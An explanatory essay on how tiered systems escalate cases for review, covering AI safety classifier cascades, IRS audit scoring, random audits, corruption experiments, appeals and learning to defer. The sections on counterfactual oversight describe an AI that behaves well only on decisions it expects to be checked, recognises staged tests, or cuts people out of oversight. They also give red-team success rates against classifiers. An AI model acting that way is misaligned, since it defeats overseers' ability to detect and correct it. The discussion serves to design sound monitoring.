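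Cunningham and colleagues then tried a single, larger classifier that examined each answer together with its prompt. It was harder to get past but used 50% more compute than the separate prompt and answer classifiers. Their next design was a cascade in which a small model checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a model three times its size. The small model used most of the compute. If its check takes about 1/3 as much compute as the large model's, the average exchange takes 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43, of a large-model check, and the small model accounts for 77% of that.

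The final design replaces the small model with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, so average compute falls to roughly 0.055, an eighth of what it was. The whole system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the single large classifier on everything. Part of that saving comes from more efficient software and newer models, which had already cut the large classifier's compute to about a third before the probe was added.

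The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger it. When the running score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, evaluates the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier make more independent errors than a pair of ordinary classifiers do, and the earlier comparison of judges showed that a second opinion adds little when it repeats the first one's mistakes.

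Anthropic tested the design on live traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, but the full system flagged only 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 cases it received. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm triggers another check without blocking anyone's answer. The full system's false-positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%, since that figure includes any real threats.

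A system that missed every harmful request would also flag very little, so the low flag rate has to be read alongside tests on harmful requests. Anthropic paid people to try to defeat the final system, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the earlier pair of classifiers, a rate nearly four times as high. One weakness is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the result gives no sign that the savings weakened the defence.

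OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-level monitor. Fast classifiers, some of which use activations as probes do, first check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any classifier flags the content, a second model reasons about what kind of threat the response poses, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. In some higher-risk uses, additional activation classifiers can pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

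Sorting by topic is a cruder use of suspicion than Anthropic's, because it may escalate a student's question about viruses along with a dangerous one. But it makes the first level's job easier, since that level only has to recognise biology and can leave the second model to judge intent. The second model then has more to review, so this design is more attractive when dangerous topics are a small part of all traffic.

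OpenAI may also escalate a user's account to deeper automated review, and in some cases to a person, when the user's activity crosses a risk threshold. The company argues that a single miss matters less because someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need help many times. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported an early recall of 93.5% on the key prompts in a set of biological test tasks. At that rate, five misses in a row would be about a one-in-a-million event if misses were independent. Misses on one person's similar requests are unlikely to be independent, so repetition gives less protection than this calculation suggests, though the protection may still be considerable.

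Some cascades save less than this. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a team that had a cheap model grade answers and send the doubtful ones to a stronger judge. Together they kept nearly all of the stronger judge's accuracy and cost a little over half as much as using the stronger judge for every answer. Relative to running the second check on every case, a two-tier cascade costs roughly the first check's cost as a fraction of the second's, plus the share of cases escalated. Anthropic saves a lot because its first check is cheap compared with its second and escalates few cases.

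### How the IRS scores tax returns

Tax agencies were ranking cases by suspicion long before AI companies existed. The IRS keeps most details of its selection methods secret so that taxpayers can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit, but the general approach is public. Each year the IRS picks a random sample of taxpayers for research audits, in which examiners go through a return almost line by line whether or not it looks suspicious. It did between 13,500 and 15,500 of these audits a year from 2010 to 2014, and they made up about 2% of audited returns for tax year 2014.

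The IRS uses research audits to learn which entries tend to go with unpaid tax among taxpayers in general. Its statisticians can fit a formula to the results, apply it to every return and rank the returns by score. The agency's long-standing general score, DIF, is built this way. Other audit programs use fixed rules or scores aimed at a particular problem, and examiners may look over the top returns before an audit begins.

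Someone also has to decide what the score should predict. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black et al., 2022) reports that the IRS's model has historically estimated whether a taxpayer misreported. A model that predicts only whether there is an error ranks a likely $200 error the same as an equally likely $200,000 error. Estimating the amount instead changes which income groups the IRS audits.

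Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found a more troubling effect of this choice. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated from names and neighbourhoods how likely each taxpayer was to be Black. They then used two methods whose errors run in opposite directions, so the two figures are lower and upper limits for the true gap.

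Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that the government pays even to those who owe no tax. In recent years, 40% or more of individual audits have involved returns claiming it. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explains only part of the gap, because even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The gap also appeared among claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax, so differences in how much they owed don't explain it.

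An automated program selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, with no examiner reviewing its choices. The IRS has said publicly that the program's model targets credits people were not entitled to. It doesn't target underreported tax in general. Suppose one claimant hides business income and underpays by $10,000 in total, $2,000 of it through credits, while another claims $4,000 in credits for a child who doesn't qualify and makes no other error. The model would probably rank the second claimant higher, although the first has cost the government more than twice as much.

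Elzayn and colleagues found roughly this when they simulated different scores on data from random audits. The claimants who underreported most tended to have substantial business income that they had largely hidden, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, which produces larger corrections to credits. A score aimed at credits therefore selected Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants, while a score aimed at all underreported tax selected them at lower rates.

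The proposed remedy is to base the score on total underreported tax while auditing the same number of EITC claimants. The simulations suggest that this would reduce the share of audited taxpayers who are Black and also uncover more unpaid tax. Each audit would cost more, though, because checking business income takes more work. Most EITC audits happen by mail and ask for a few documents, such as proof that a child lives with the taxpayer. To make the change, the IRS would need either more money or fewer audits than the simulations assume.

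Elzayn and colleagues also found that the gap was larger than differences in overclaimed credits would predict. One possible reason is that the available data, such as custody records, predict eligibility less well for some groups than for others. Their evidence for this is only suggestive because they could not publish or fully test the real model.

The study is mainly evidence that the IRS gave its score too narrow a target, rather than evidence against scoring itself. Ranking by suspicion finds more of whatever the organization has defined as bad, and if that definition is poor, a better model would only find the cases that fit it more efficiently. An AI company could make the same mistake if it trained a monitor mostly on incidents of deleted files because those are easy to confirm. Reviewers might then rarely see actions that quietly copied private data.

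### Learning only from past audits

Critics object that an organization can train a score only on cases it has already audited, because those are the only cases whose outcomes it knows. It chose those cases because an earlier score ranked them high. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

In the three-band example, a year of top-down auditing would produce many outcomes from the high band, some from the middle and none from the low. If the organization treated unaudited cases as good, its next score would rank the low band even lower, however many bad cases it contained. A new kind of misconduct that scored low could stay there indefinitely. Overall recall might still look good. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that answers 99% of questions correctly but fails every time on one type of question about drug interactions.

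The objection is right about any organization that audits only its highest-scoring cases and retrains on the results, but others can train their scores on other data. The IRS also conducts research audits, and Elzayn and colleagues relied on nearly 72,000 of them because ordinary audits could not show what the IRS would have found with a different score.

AI companies can also make their own examples. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic conversations, and Google's cybersecurity experts collect and label harmful and harmless prompts. Neither company has to wait for an earlier monitor to find a harmful request before training on one. But such a set contains only what its makers thought to include. When Kramár and colleagues trained a standard type of probe on short prompts, it missed 10% of short harmful requests but 88% of harmful requests inside very long prompts.

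They found two ways to fix this. Training on long prompts worked but made training 22 times as expensive. The cheaper fix was to have the probe score short stretches of text separately and keep the highest score, which cut the misses on long prompts to 3% without any long examples in training. But they knew about the problem only because they had built a test set of long prompts. If a kind of harmful request is missing from both the training data and the tests, a company may have no sign that its score fails to catch those requests.

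Supporters of escalating the most suspicious cases therefore have to spend part of the budget on cases that their score would never pick. They can do this and still catch almost as many bad cases. In the plan with the second check, the least productive audits are those of high-band cases that the check didn't flag, only 5% of which are bad. Moving eight of these audits, or 2% of the budget, to cases picked at random would reduce the number of bad cases found by less than 0.5 on average.

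## The case for choosing cases at random

Those eight audits are a random slice, the part of the review budget that goes to cases picked by chance. People who favour random selection want a much larger slice, to measure the lower tier's true error rate and to deter misconduct everywhere. Both aims mostly concern cases that reviewers never open, so random selection always looks wasteful to someone who only counts bad cases caught per audit.

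### Measuring the true error rate

Suppose the organization in the three-band example keeps going until it has handled 1,000,000 cases, 10,000 of them bad, and can audit 40,000. If it chose all 40,000 at random, auditors would find about 400 bad cases, and the organization could conclude that roughly 1% of its cases are bad. It could make this estimate without guessing beforehand what bad cases look like.

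It would also miss thousands of bad cases that it could have found using its scores. A better plan is to audit every band, but at different rates. The table shows what auditors would find on average.

| Score band | Cases | Chance of audit | Audits | Bad cases found | Weight | Estimated bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30,000 | Certain | 30,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Middle | 170,000 | 1 in 25 | 6,800 | 120 | 25 | 3,000 |
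| Low | 800,000 | 1 in 250 | 3,200 | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 40,000 | 6,124 | | 10,000 |

About 15% of the audited cases are bad, which is 15 times the true rate, because most audits went to the high band. To correct for this, the organization weights each bad case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated bad cases = sum of 1/p over the bad cases found

Here p is the case's chance of being audited. A bad case from the low band had one chance in 250, so it stands for 250 bad cases, 249 of which nobody opened. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz-Thompson method. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are worthless, because the weights depend only on the audit chances the organization set.

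The method requires every case to have some chance of selection, and the organization must know that chance. Nobody can correct the Supreme Court's 75% reversal rate this way, because the justices choose petitions by judgment and no one can say what chance a particular petition had.

The estimate for the low band is noisy. Auditors would find four bad cases there on average, but by chance they might find two or six, which would move the estimate to 500 or 1,500. They would still notice a large change. If bad cases in the low band quadrupled, auditors would find about 16, which chance alone would almost never produce. The 3,200 low-band audits would have caught about 56 bad cases in the middle band, so auditing the low band means catching about 52 fewer bad cases, less than 1% of the total.

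### What a clean sample can prove

Say auditors examine 3,000 cases at random and find nothing wrong. If one case in 1,000 were bad, each audit would have a 0.999 chance of turning up a good case, and the chance of 3,000 good ones in a row would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 cases would be clean only about one time in 20, and a higher rate would produce a clean sample less often. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero or close to zero. In general, when all n cases in a sample are clean, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

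That is a weak guarantee for a system that takes a million actions a day. In the earlier example, 100 of those actions were harmful, or 1 in 10,000, and a random sample of 3,000 would miss all of them 74% of the time. A clean sample would be compatible with up to 1,000 harmful actions a day. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, people would have to read 30,000 clean cases, which would use the whole review budget of 500 a day for two months. For a rate of 1 in a million, they would need 3,000,000 clean cases, which would take more than 16 years.

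This limit comes from the number of cases, so better reviewers can't remove it, but with worse reviewers the same number of cases rules out less. If reviewers recognise only 13.6% of the harmful actions they read, as Anthropic's testers did, 3,000 apparently clean cases show only that the rate of harmful actions is probably below 1 in 136.

Measuring the rate of grave failures also doesn't prevent them. If just one of the million actions would be a disaster, a random sample of 500 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it, and the audit may come after the damage.

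In *Low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. He measures the stakes by multiplying the most harm one decision can do by the number of decisions an AI system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. If the product is small, developers can find mistakes by sampling and train them out before the harm adds up, but if it is large, good average behaviour offers little assurance.

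Random audits are a poor defence against rare disasters, which Christiano treated as a separate problem in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). One idea there is the obvious alternative, a red team that deliberately searches for situations in which the system fails, but Christiano doubted that this could work on its own. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that the search can also require too many resources when the failures are extremely rare.

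### No safe place to misbehave

The deterrence argument rests on a simple condition. Someone who weighs up cheating like a bet will stay honest if

chance of audit × penalty > gain from cheating

where the penalty is everything a caught cheat loses, including the money paid back. Take a taxpayer who could save $1,000 by hiding some income. If the agency audits 4% of returns at random, the penalty has to exceed $25,000. At one audit in 250 it has to exceed $250,000. If the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough.

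The condition has to hold wherever people might cheat, so a high average audit rate can be misleading. An agency that audits the 4% of returns with the highest scores has the same average rate as one that audits 4% at random, but at the first agency, anyone who knows how to keep a low score runs no risk of an audit.

These figures also show how hard it is to deter people with random audits alone. Few agencies can take $25,000 from someone who evaded $1,000, and if an audit finds the hidden income only half the time, the figure doubles. In practice the condition is somewhat too pessimistic. Many people are honest anyway, some overestimate the risk, and repeated cheating is more dangerous than a single attempt, since a person who cheats every year for 20 years at a 4% audit rate has a 56% chance of at least one audit. (Economists' equilibrium models of auditing, in which each side responds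 to the other, come up in a later section.)

Deterrence favours higher audit rates for people with more to gain. With a fixed penalty of $50,000, deterring someone who would gain $10,000 takes an audit rate above 20%, while about 0.2% is enough for someone who would gain $100. A uniform lottery therefore audits the second person too often and the first too rarely.

### Experiments in Denmark, Indonesia and Brazil

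Several governments have tested the effects of audits by assigning them at random. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

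The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The second year tested deterrence. Past audits and letters threatening an audit both affected the income that people reported themselves, but had no effect on third-party income. This fits the deterrence condition. A computer that matches every wage slip already makes detection nearly certain, so an audit adds nothing there. The results support random audits as a way to learn where people cheat, but they support the threat of audit only where evasion isn't already nearly certain to be detected.

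*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Olken measured theft by comparing the villages' official accounts with independent engineers' estimates of what each finished road should have cost. In some randomly chosen villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, and missing spending fell by eight percentage points. The working-paper version reports that this drop was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

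Olken also tested monitoring by ordinary villagers. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials of anti-poverty policy, he invited them to the meetings where officials accounted for the money and, in some villages, also gave them anonymous comment forms. This had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because villagers know whether they got paid but can't easily tell how much gravel is under a road.

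Olken's result is good evidence that a high chance of audit deters theft, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of random selection. The experiment assigned villages to the audit group at random, but every village in that group then expected an audit. Because the experiment raised the chance of audit from 4% to 100%, it doesn't show whether an organization would change behaviour by reviewing a random 2% or 5% of cases.

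From 2003 to 2015, Brazil's federal government drew municipalities at random and audited how they had spent federal money. The average municipality received about R$15 million (US$4.7 million) a year in federal transfers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. The auditors stayed only two weeks, which left local officials little time to win them over.

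Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, so the lottery drew some municipalities more than once. These repeat draws allow a fair comparison between municipalities with and without an earlier audit, because only chance determined which had one.

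An 8% reduction is modest, and smaller than Olken's eight percentage points, which are a share of all project spending rather than of the corruption. But every municipality in the lottery already knew it might be audited. If that knowledge made all of them more careful, the comparison would miss the effect, because it would be present in both groups. The 8% measures the effect of an audit on the municipality that had it, and does not measure how much corruption there would have been with no lottery.

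Ferrali and Kim got less encouraging results when they studied the same audits' effects on officials rather than politicians in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*. The only short-run improvement they found was in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, where it lasted four years. They were surprised to find so little improvement, since the same audits do remove corrupt politicians from office and corrupt officials can face severe sanctions under Brazilian law. Elected mayors may have more to fear from a published audit than clerks do.

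### Random inspections of Indian factories

None of those studies compared random audits with the same number of audits chosen by someone who knew the field. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) made that comparison and found that random selection performed much worse.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which enforces emission limits on factories in western India. The board doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, and had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing where to send inspectors. Compliance in those plants rose only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board chose itself.

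Duflo and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of worse targeting. They modeled a regulator that sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most, and used the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. The board targeted aggressively. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, the board's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

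Unlike the threefold figure, the weak effect of doubling inspections does not depend on the model. It is evidence against expecting much deterrence from a somewhat higher random rate. The deterrence condition may explain why the result differs so much from Indonesia's. A plant changes its behaviour when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of cleaning up, and going from one inspection a year to two may leave most plants well short of that point. A village that goes from a 4% risk of audit to certain audit has probably passed it. Random inspections also fall mostly on plants with minor violations or none, where there is little pollution to prevent.

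So where the higher tier has a useful signal and wants to change the behaviour of the worst offenders, it should follow the signal. The measurement argument for random selection still holds, and the study illustrates it. A regulator that inspects only the plants it suspects has trouble finding out how accurate its suspicions are, and in Gujarat random inspections supplied the comparison. Duflo and colleagues also found that the board's information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

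### Revenue and an estimate from the same audits

The IRS uses research audits to measure unpaid tax and separate, ordinary audits to collect it. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the agency to see whether one set of audits could do both (*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, 2022).

Their method, adaptive bin sampling, starts with a model that predicts how much tax an audit of each return would recover. It can automatically select a few returns with the highest predictions. It then groups the rest into bins of similar risk, draws a bin in a lottery that favours riskier bins, and picks a return at random from that bin. Low-risk returns keep a small chance of selection, and the agency knows each return's chance, so it can weight the results as in the three-band example. One setting controls how strongly the lottery favours risk, from almost random selection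 to nearly always picking the riskiest returns.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose correct results were already known. Each year the program chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000 and received the results a year later, as the real agency would. They repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

| Method | Tax found | Average error of estimate | Spread of estimates | Audits finding under $200 |
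|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random picks | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found the most money, $43.6 million, but the model's estimate of the average underpayment across all returns was then wrong by about 16% on average. The estimate's narrow spread would have made it look trustworthy. Adding some randomly chosen returns cut the error to 6%. Adaptive bin sampling removed nearly all of the error and found only about $2 million less, a difference within the margin of error.

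In exchange, its estimates varied widely, with a spread of 31%. Any single estimate could easily be off by a third, although the errors cancel out over many repetitions. A gentler setting reduced the spread to 24.5% and cost another $1 million. The spread was wide partly because the test had a small budget. The IRS's real research program does about 25 times as many audits a year, which by the usual square-root rule would shrink the spread to about a fifth of its size.

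The choice between a steady estimate with a hidden bias and a noisy one that is right on average depends on how the estimate will be used. Henderson and colleagues argue that public agencies need estimates that are right on average, even if they are noisy, and US budget rules from 2018 required statistically valid estimates of improper payments. A company that only wants to know whether things got worse since last month might reasonably accept some bias if it stays constant.

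The last column of the table shows that more than half of the random audits found less than $200. These audits put honest or nearly honest taxpayers through an examination for nothing, which is a real fairness problem with random selection. It matters much less when the audit consists of reading an AI system's log, or when an agency checks its own work, as the US Board of Veterans' Appeals does with a sample of its decisions.

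### An AI that doesn't know which decisions people will check

Christiano has proposed building random selection into the way an AI system makes decisions. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, each time the system needs a person's judgment, it selects the decision for review with a small probability of, say, 0.001%. A person studies only the selected decisions and gives a verdict on each, possibly long after the system has acted. Whether or not a decision is selected, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if asked.

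If the system made a million decisions a day, people would see about ten. They could spend hours on a choice the system made in a second, or discuss it as a group. Their verdicts train the system to predict better and keep the reviewers in practice. Christiano argues that if the system predicts well, the remaining failures are either rare prediction mistakes or things the person would have got wrong too.

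All of this depends on the system being unable to tell which decisions a person will review. Otherwise it could learn to behave well on those and do anything on the rest, and training would never correct it because every verdict would be favourable.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* gives Christiano's solution, which is to wait until the system has decided and then choose which cases to check by a method it can't predict. The system then can't tell checked decisions from unchecked ones when it makes them, so good behaviour on the checked ones should carry over to the rest. Christiano thinks a cryptographically secure coin would be overkill for most present uses. A system seems more likely to learn which decisions get checked from an ordinary pattern, such as people reviewing only decisions made during office hours. Staged tests are weaker than random checks of real work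 because a system may recognise a test. The Alignment Research Center lists this among the weaknesses of training against deliberate attacks, since an intelligent system might avoid acting catastrophically whenever it suspects it is in training.

Hiding which cases will be randomly chosen for human review doesn't make the reviewer's verdict correct. In his grant summary, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), Christiano lists as an open problem how people can oversee work too complex for them to reason about unaided. Secrecy also wouldn't restrain a system that wanted to cut people out altogether. Christiano says such a system would have many opportunities to do so under any form of oversight.

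The system would also learn slowly. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* calculates that if people check 1% of decisions at random, the system makes 99 bad decisions on average before the one that draws a correction. If they check 0.001%, it makes about 100,000. At that rate, an AI company whose agents take 100 harmful actions a day would wait almost three years, on average, for a person to see the first one. Christiano calls this the biggest reason to check a significant share of decisions, and expects some method other than pure chance to do better.

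## The case for letting those below raise the alarm

A person harmed by a decision often knows about the mistake long before a random audit would reach it. A claimant can see that the benefit office recorded the wrong income. Inside the system, an outvoted judge may know where the majority went wrong, and a clerk may remember which files they guessed on. Supporters of escalation on complaint want all these people to be able to trigger review, so that the higher tier can use what they know without searching for it.

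Congress can't follow everything that federal agencies do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave the two approaches to overseeing them their usual names. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for trouble itself. With "fire alarms", it waits for citizens and interest groups to complain, so the people affected do much of the looking. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that waiting is often more efficient. Random audits and suspicion scores are both patrols in this sense, because the higher tier spends effort looking whether or not anything is wrong.

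American courts can do little to look for errors themselves, because they may decide only the disputes that people bring them. According to *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2014), higher courts therefore depend on alarms such as appeals, dissents and outside groups' briefs. Even the Supreme Court selects cases by importance, but only from those in which somebody has complained.

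### Who bothers to appeal

The cost of appealing can help a higher court find mistakes. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) assumes that losing parties often know whether the court made a mistake. If appealing costs the right amount, those who were wronged will appeal and the rest will not. The higher court then reviews only cases that probably contain an error, which may be cheaper than improving every trial.

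Suppose 1,000 people lose in court, 100 of them because of a mistake, and winning an appeal would be worth $50,000 to each. The appeals court reverses 80% of mistaken decisions and mistakenly reverses 10% of correct ones. An appeal is then worth $40,000 on average to a wronged person and $5,000 to anyone else who lost.

If an appeal costs $3,000, all 1,000 people will appeal, and the court will correct 80 mistakes and overturn 90 correct decisions. A $10,000 filing fee would raise the total cost to $13,000, which is too high for people who rightly lost but still worthwhile for the 100 who were wronged. The court would then hear 100 cases instead of 1,000, correct the same 80 mistakes and overturn no correct decisions. If it reviewed 100 cases at random, it would correct only about eight mistakes.

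Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives the general condition. Let Rₑ be the average return from an appeal after an error, Rₙ the return when there was no error, c the cost of appealing and f the fee. Only wronged people appeal if

Rₑ > c + f > Rₙ

If c alone is greater than Rₑ, even wronged people stay away, and the state needs to pay a subsidy instead of charging a fee.

One fee can't work for every case. Someone wrongly denied $10,000 would expect only $8,000 from an appeal, so they would not pay a $13,000 fee to bring it. When $500,000 is at stake, even people who were rightly denied would expect $50,000, so they would all appeal. A deposit that the court returns to successful appellants is better for small claims. A $10,000 deposit would cost wrongly denied people $2,000 on average and rightly denied people $9,000, so the person wrongly denied $10,000 would now appeal. The deposit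 still wouldn't deter weak appeals over $500,000.

Edward Schwartz objected that judges might draw conclusions from the appeal itself. If only wronged people appeal, a judge who knows this could reverse without studying the case, and then everyone would have a reason to appeal. Shavell answered that judges should base their decisions on what happened at trial, and that the teachers of civil procedure he consulted thought it would be unseemly to cite the mere fact of an appeal. That convention offers less protection outside the courts, where a busy reviewer may learn to side with whoever complains.

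Real litigants don't sort themselves this neatly. Shavell (2010) reports in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. Appellants don't pay the court's costs or the other side's, so they have reason to appeal too often. Fees could correct this in principle, but Shavell sees substantial obstacles, partly because the authorities lack the information to set fees well.

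Shavell's main proposal is to let losing parties choose between a full appeal and discretionary review, which starts with a cheaper preliminary look. In his example, an appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. From the preliminary look, the court learns whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%.

For an appellant who starts with a 25% chance, a full appeal costs $100,000 and produces an average benefit of only $62,500. A preliminary look has an 18.75% chance of bringing good news, and an appeal after good news is worth $125,000 more than it costs. The look is therefore worth about $23,400, slightly more than its price. With these figures, the preliminary look is the best choice when the initial chance is between about 23% and 69%. Below that range, the appellant should drop the case. Above it, a full appeal makes more sense because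 the look would usually just confirm that the case deserves one.

The court can't sort cases this way by itself because it knows nothing about a case until it has spent resources reviewing it, but the appellant already has an estimate of the case's strength. A cheap first look would also help people who can't afford a full appeal. Yet Shavell found no legal system that offers both a first look and a full appeal at the same level.

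### The threat of a dissent

Alarms can also improve decisions that nobody challenges. A judge who dislikes being reversed has a reason to avoid rulings that would provoke an appeal. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, points out that when judges correctly foresee which rulings would be appealed, society gets better decisions without paying for the appeals.

Beim and colleagues model this effect for a judge who might dissent. Two judges on a panel of three form a majority, and the third can write a dissent, which takes effort. The higher court sees the ruling and any dissent, but must review the case to learn the facts. Nobody on the panel knows how burdensome a review would be for the higher court at that moment. If the higher court reviews the case and reverses the ruling, the majority suffers some embarrassment.

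Suppose the cases concern police searches. The majority wants to strike down almost all of them, while the higher court would allow all but the most intrusive. The disagreements most useful to the higher court are about mild searches, which it cares a lot about allowing and the majority cares only a little about striking down.

In the model, a dissent is always truthful. The third judge wants a reversal, and the higher court will discover the facts if it reviews the case, so dissenting from a ruling that it would uphold is wasted effort. But a truthful dissent may reveal little about how serious the error is. If the third judge dissents only when the majority strikes down a mild search, a dissent signals a serious departure from the higher court's wishes. If the judge instead dissents over every disagreement, the higher court expects to gain less from each review and grants fewer.

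We can solve the model with the values in Beim and colleagues' numerical example if we assume searches are spread evenly on a scale from 0 (mildest) to 1. The majority would strike down all of them, but the higher court would strike down only those above 0.8. "Disputed cases" below are the searches between 0 and 0.8.

| When the third judge is willing to dissent | Chance that a dissent leads to review | Disputed cases in which the majority gives way |
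|---|---|---|
| Never | No dissents | 27% |
| Only for searches milder than about 0.44 | 36% | 55% |
| In every disputed case | 26% | 35% |

With the 0.44 limit, the majority gives way in exactly those cases where it would face a dissent, because a 36% chance of reversal and embarrassment outweighs what it would gain by striking down a fairly mild search. No dissent ever appears, but the possibility of one is enough to double the majority's compliance.

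Above 0.44, the majority cares enough about the result to risk a review, so dissents in those cases can't make it give way. They also make the average dissent less alarming, which lowers the chance of review to 26%, and the majority then stops giving way in some milder cases too. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned of the "danger of crying wolf too often". In this model, doing so damages the judge's reputation and also makes the majority comply less.

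Even a third judge who shares the higher court's views and considers the burden on it would dissent too often. The majority has already ruled by the time the judge decides whether to dissent, so holding back can't change that ruling. Beim and colleagues suggest that a judge might solve this over many cases by building a reputation for dissenting only from the worst rulings.

*Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2015) tested part of the theory using federal appeals cases from 1986 to 2002. All the active judges of an appeals court can vote to rehear a panel's case together, which happens about 1% of the time. When there was a dissenter of the kind the theory describes, the chance of a rehearing was 17% if the dissenter was ideologically close to the majority, compared with 3% if the dissenter was far from it. An objection seems to carry more weight when it comes from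 someone who would normally agree.

Dissents also mattered more where the panel and the full court were far apart, raising the chance of a rehearing by about 46 percentage points, compared with about three where they were close. These results support the account of when a dissent is credible, but they don't test the more surprising claim that frequent dissents make majorities less compliant. The 2014 paper acknowledges that compliance is hard to measure.

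### Referring a case when unsure

A lower tier that works alone has no colleague to dissent, but it can refer a case upward when it is unsure. Chow's rule says when it should. If p is the chance that the lower tier's best answer is right, it should refer the case when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of referral

In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) trace the idea to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters.

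Say a wrong benefit decision does $2,000 of harm and a referral costs $100. A clerk should then refer any claim with more than a 5% chance of error. Suppose the clerk has 1,000 claims, with a 2% chance of error on 800, a 10% chance on 150 and a 40% chance on 50. The table assumes that the specialist who receives the referrals makes no mistakes.

| Claims referred | Errors left | Harm from errors | Cost of referrals | Total |
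|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | $102,000 | $0 | $102,000 |
| The 50 most doubtful | 31 | $62,000 | $5,000 | $67,000 |
| All 200 above 5% | 16 | $32,000 | $20,000 | $52,000 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Referring every claim costs almost as much as referring none. It may also make reviewers in the higher tier careless, as Claude Code's approval prompts did with users. If the specialist has time for only 50 claims, the clerk should send the 50 most doubtful and accept a higher total cost.

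Specialists also make mistakes, so the value of a referral depends on the specialist's chance of error as well as the clerk's. If the clerk has a 40% chance of error on a claim and the specialist has a 38% chance, a referral prevents $40 of harm on average and costs $100. Referring a claim on which the clerk has a 10% chance of error and the specialist has a 1% chance is more worthwhile, because it prevents $180 of harm on average.

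Machine-learning researchers train systems to make this comparison, an approach they call learning to defer. The training data include the correct answer to each past case and a human expert's answer. From these, the system learns both how to answer and when to hand a case to the expert, so that combined errors and costs are as low as possible. It may keep a hard case if experts usually get that kind wrong too. To learn this, it needs enough examples of the expert's work on each kind of case.

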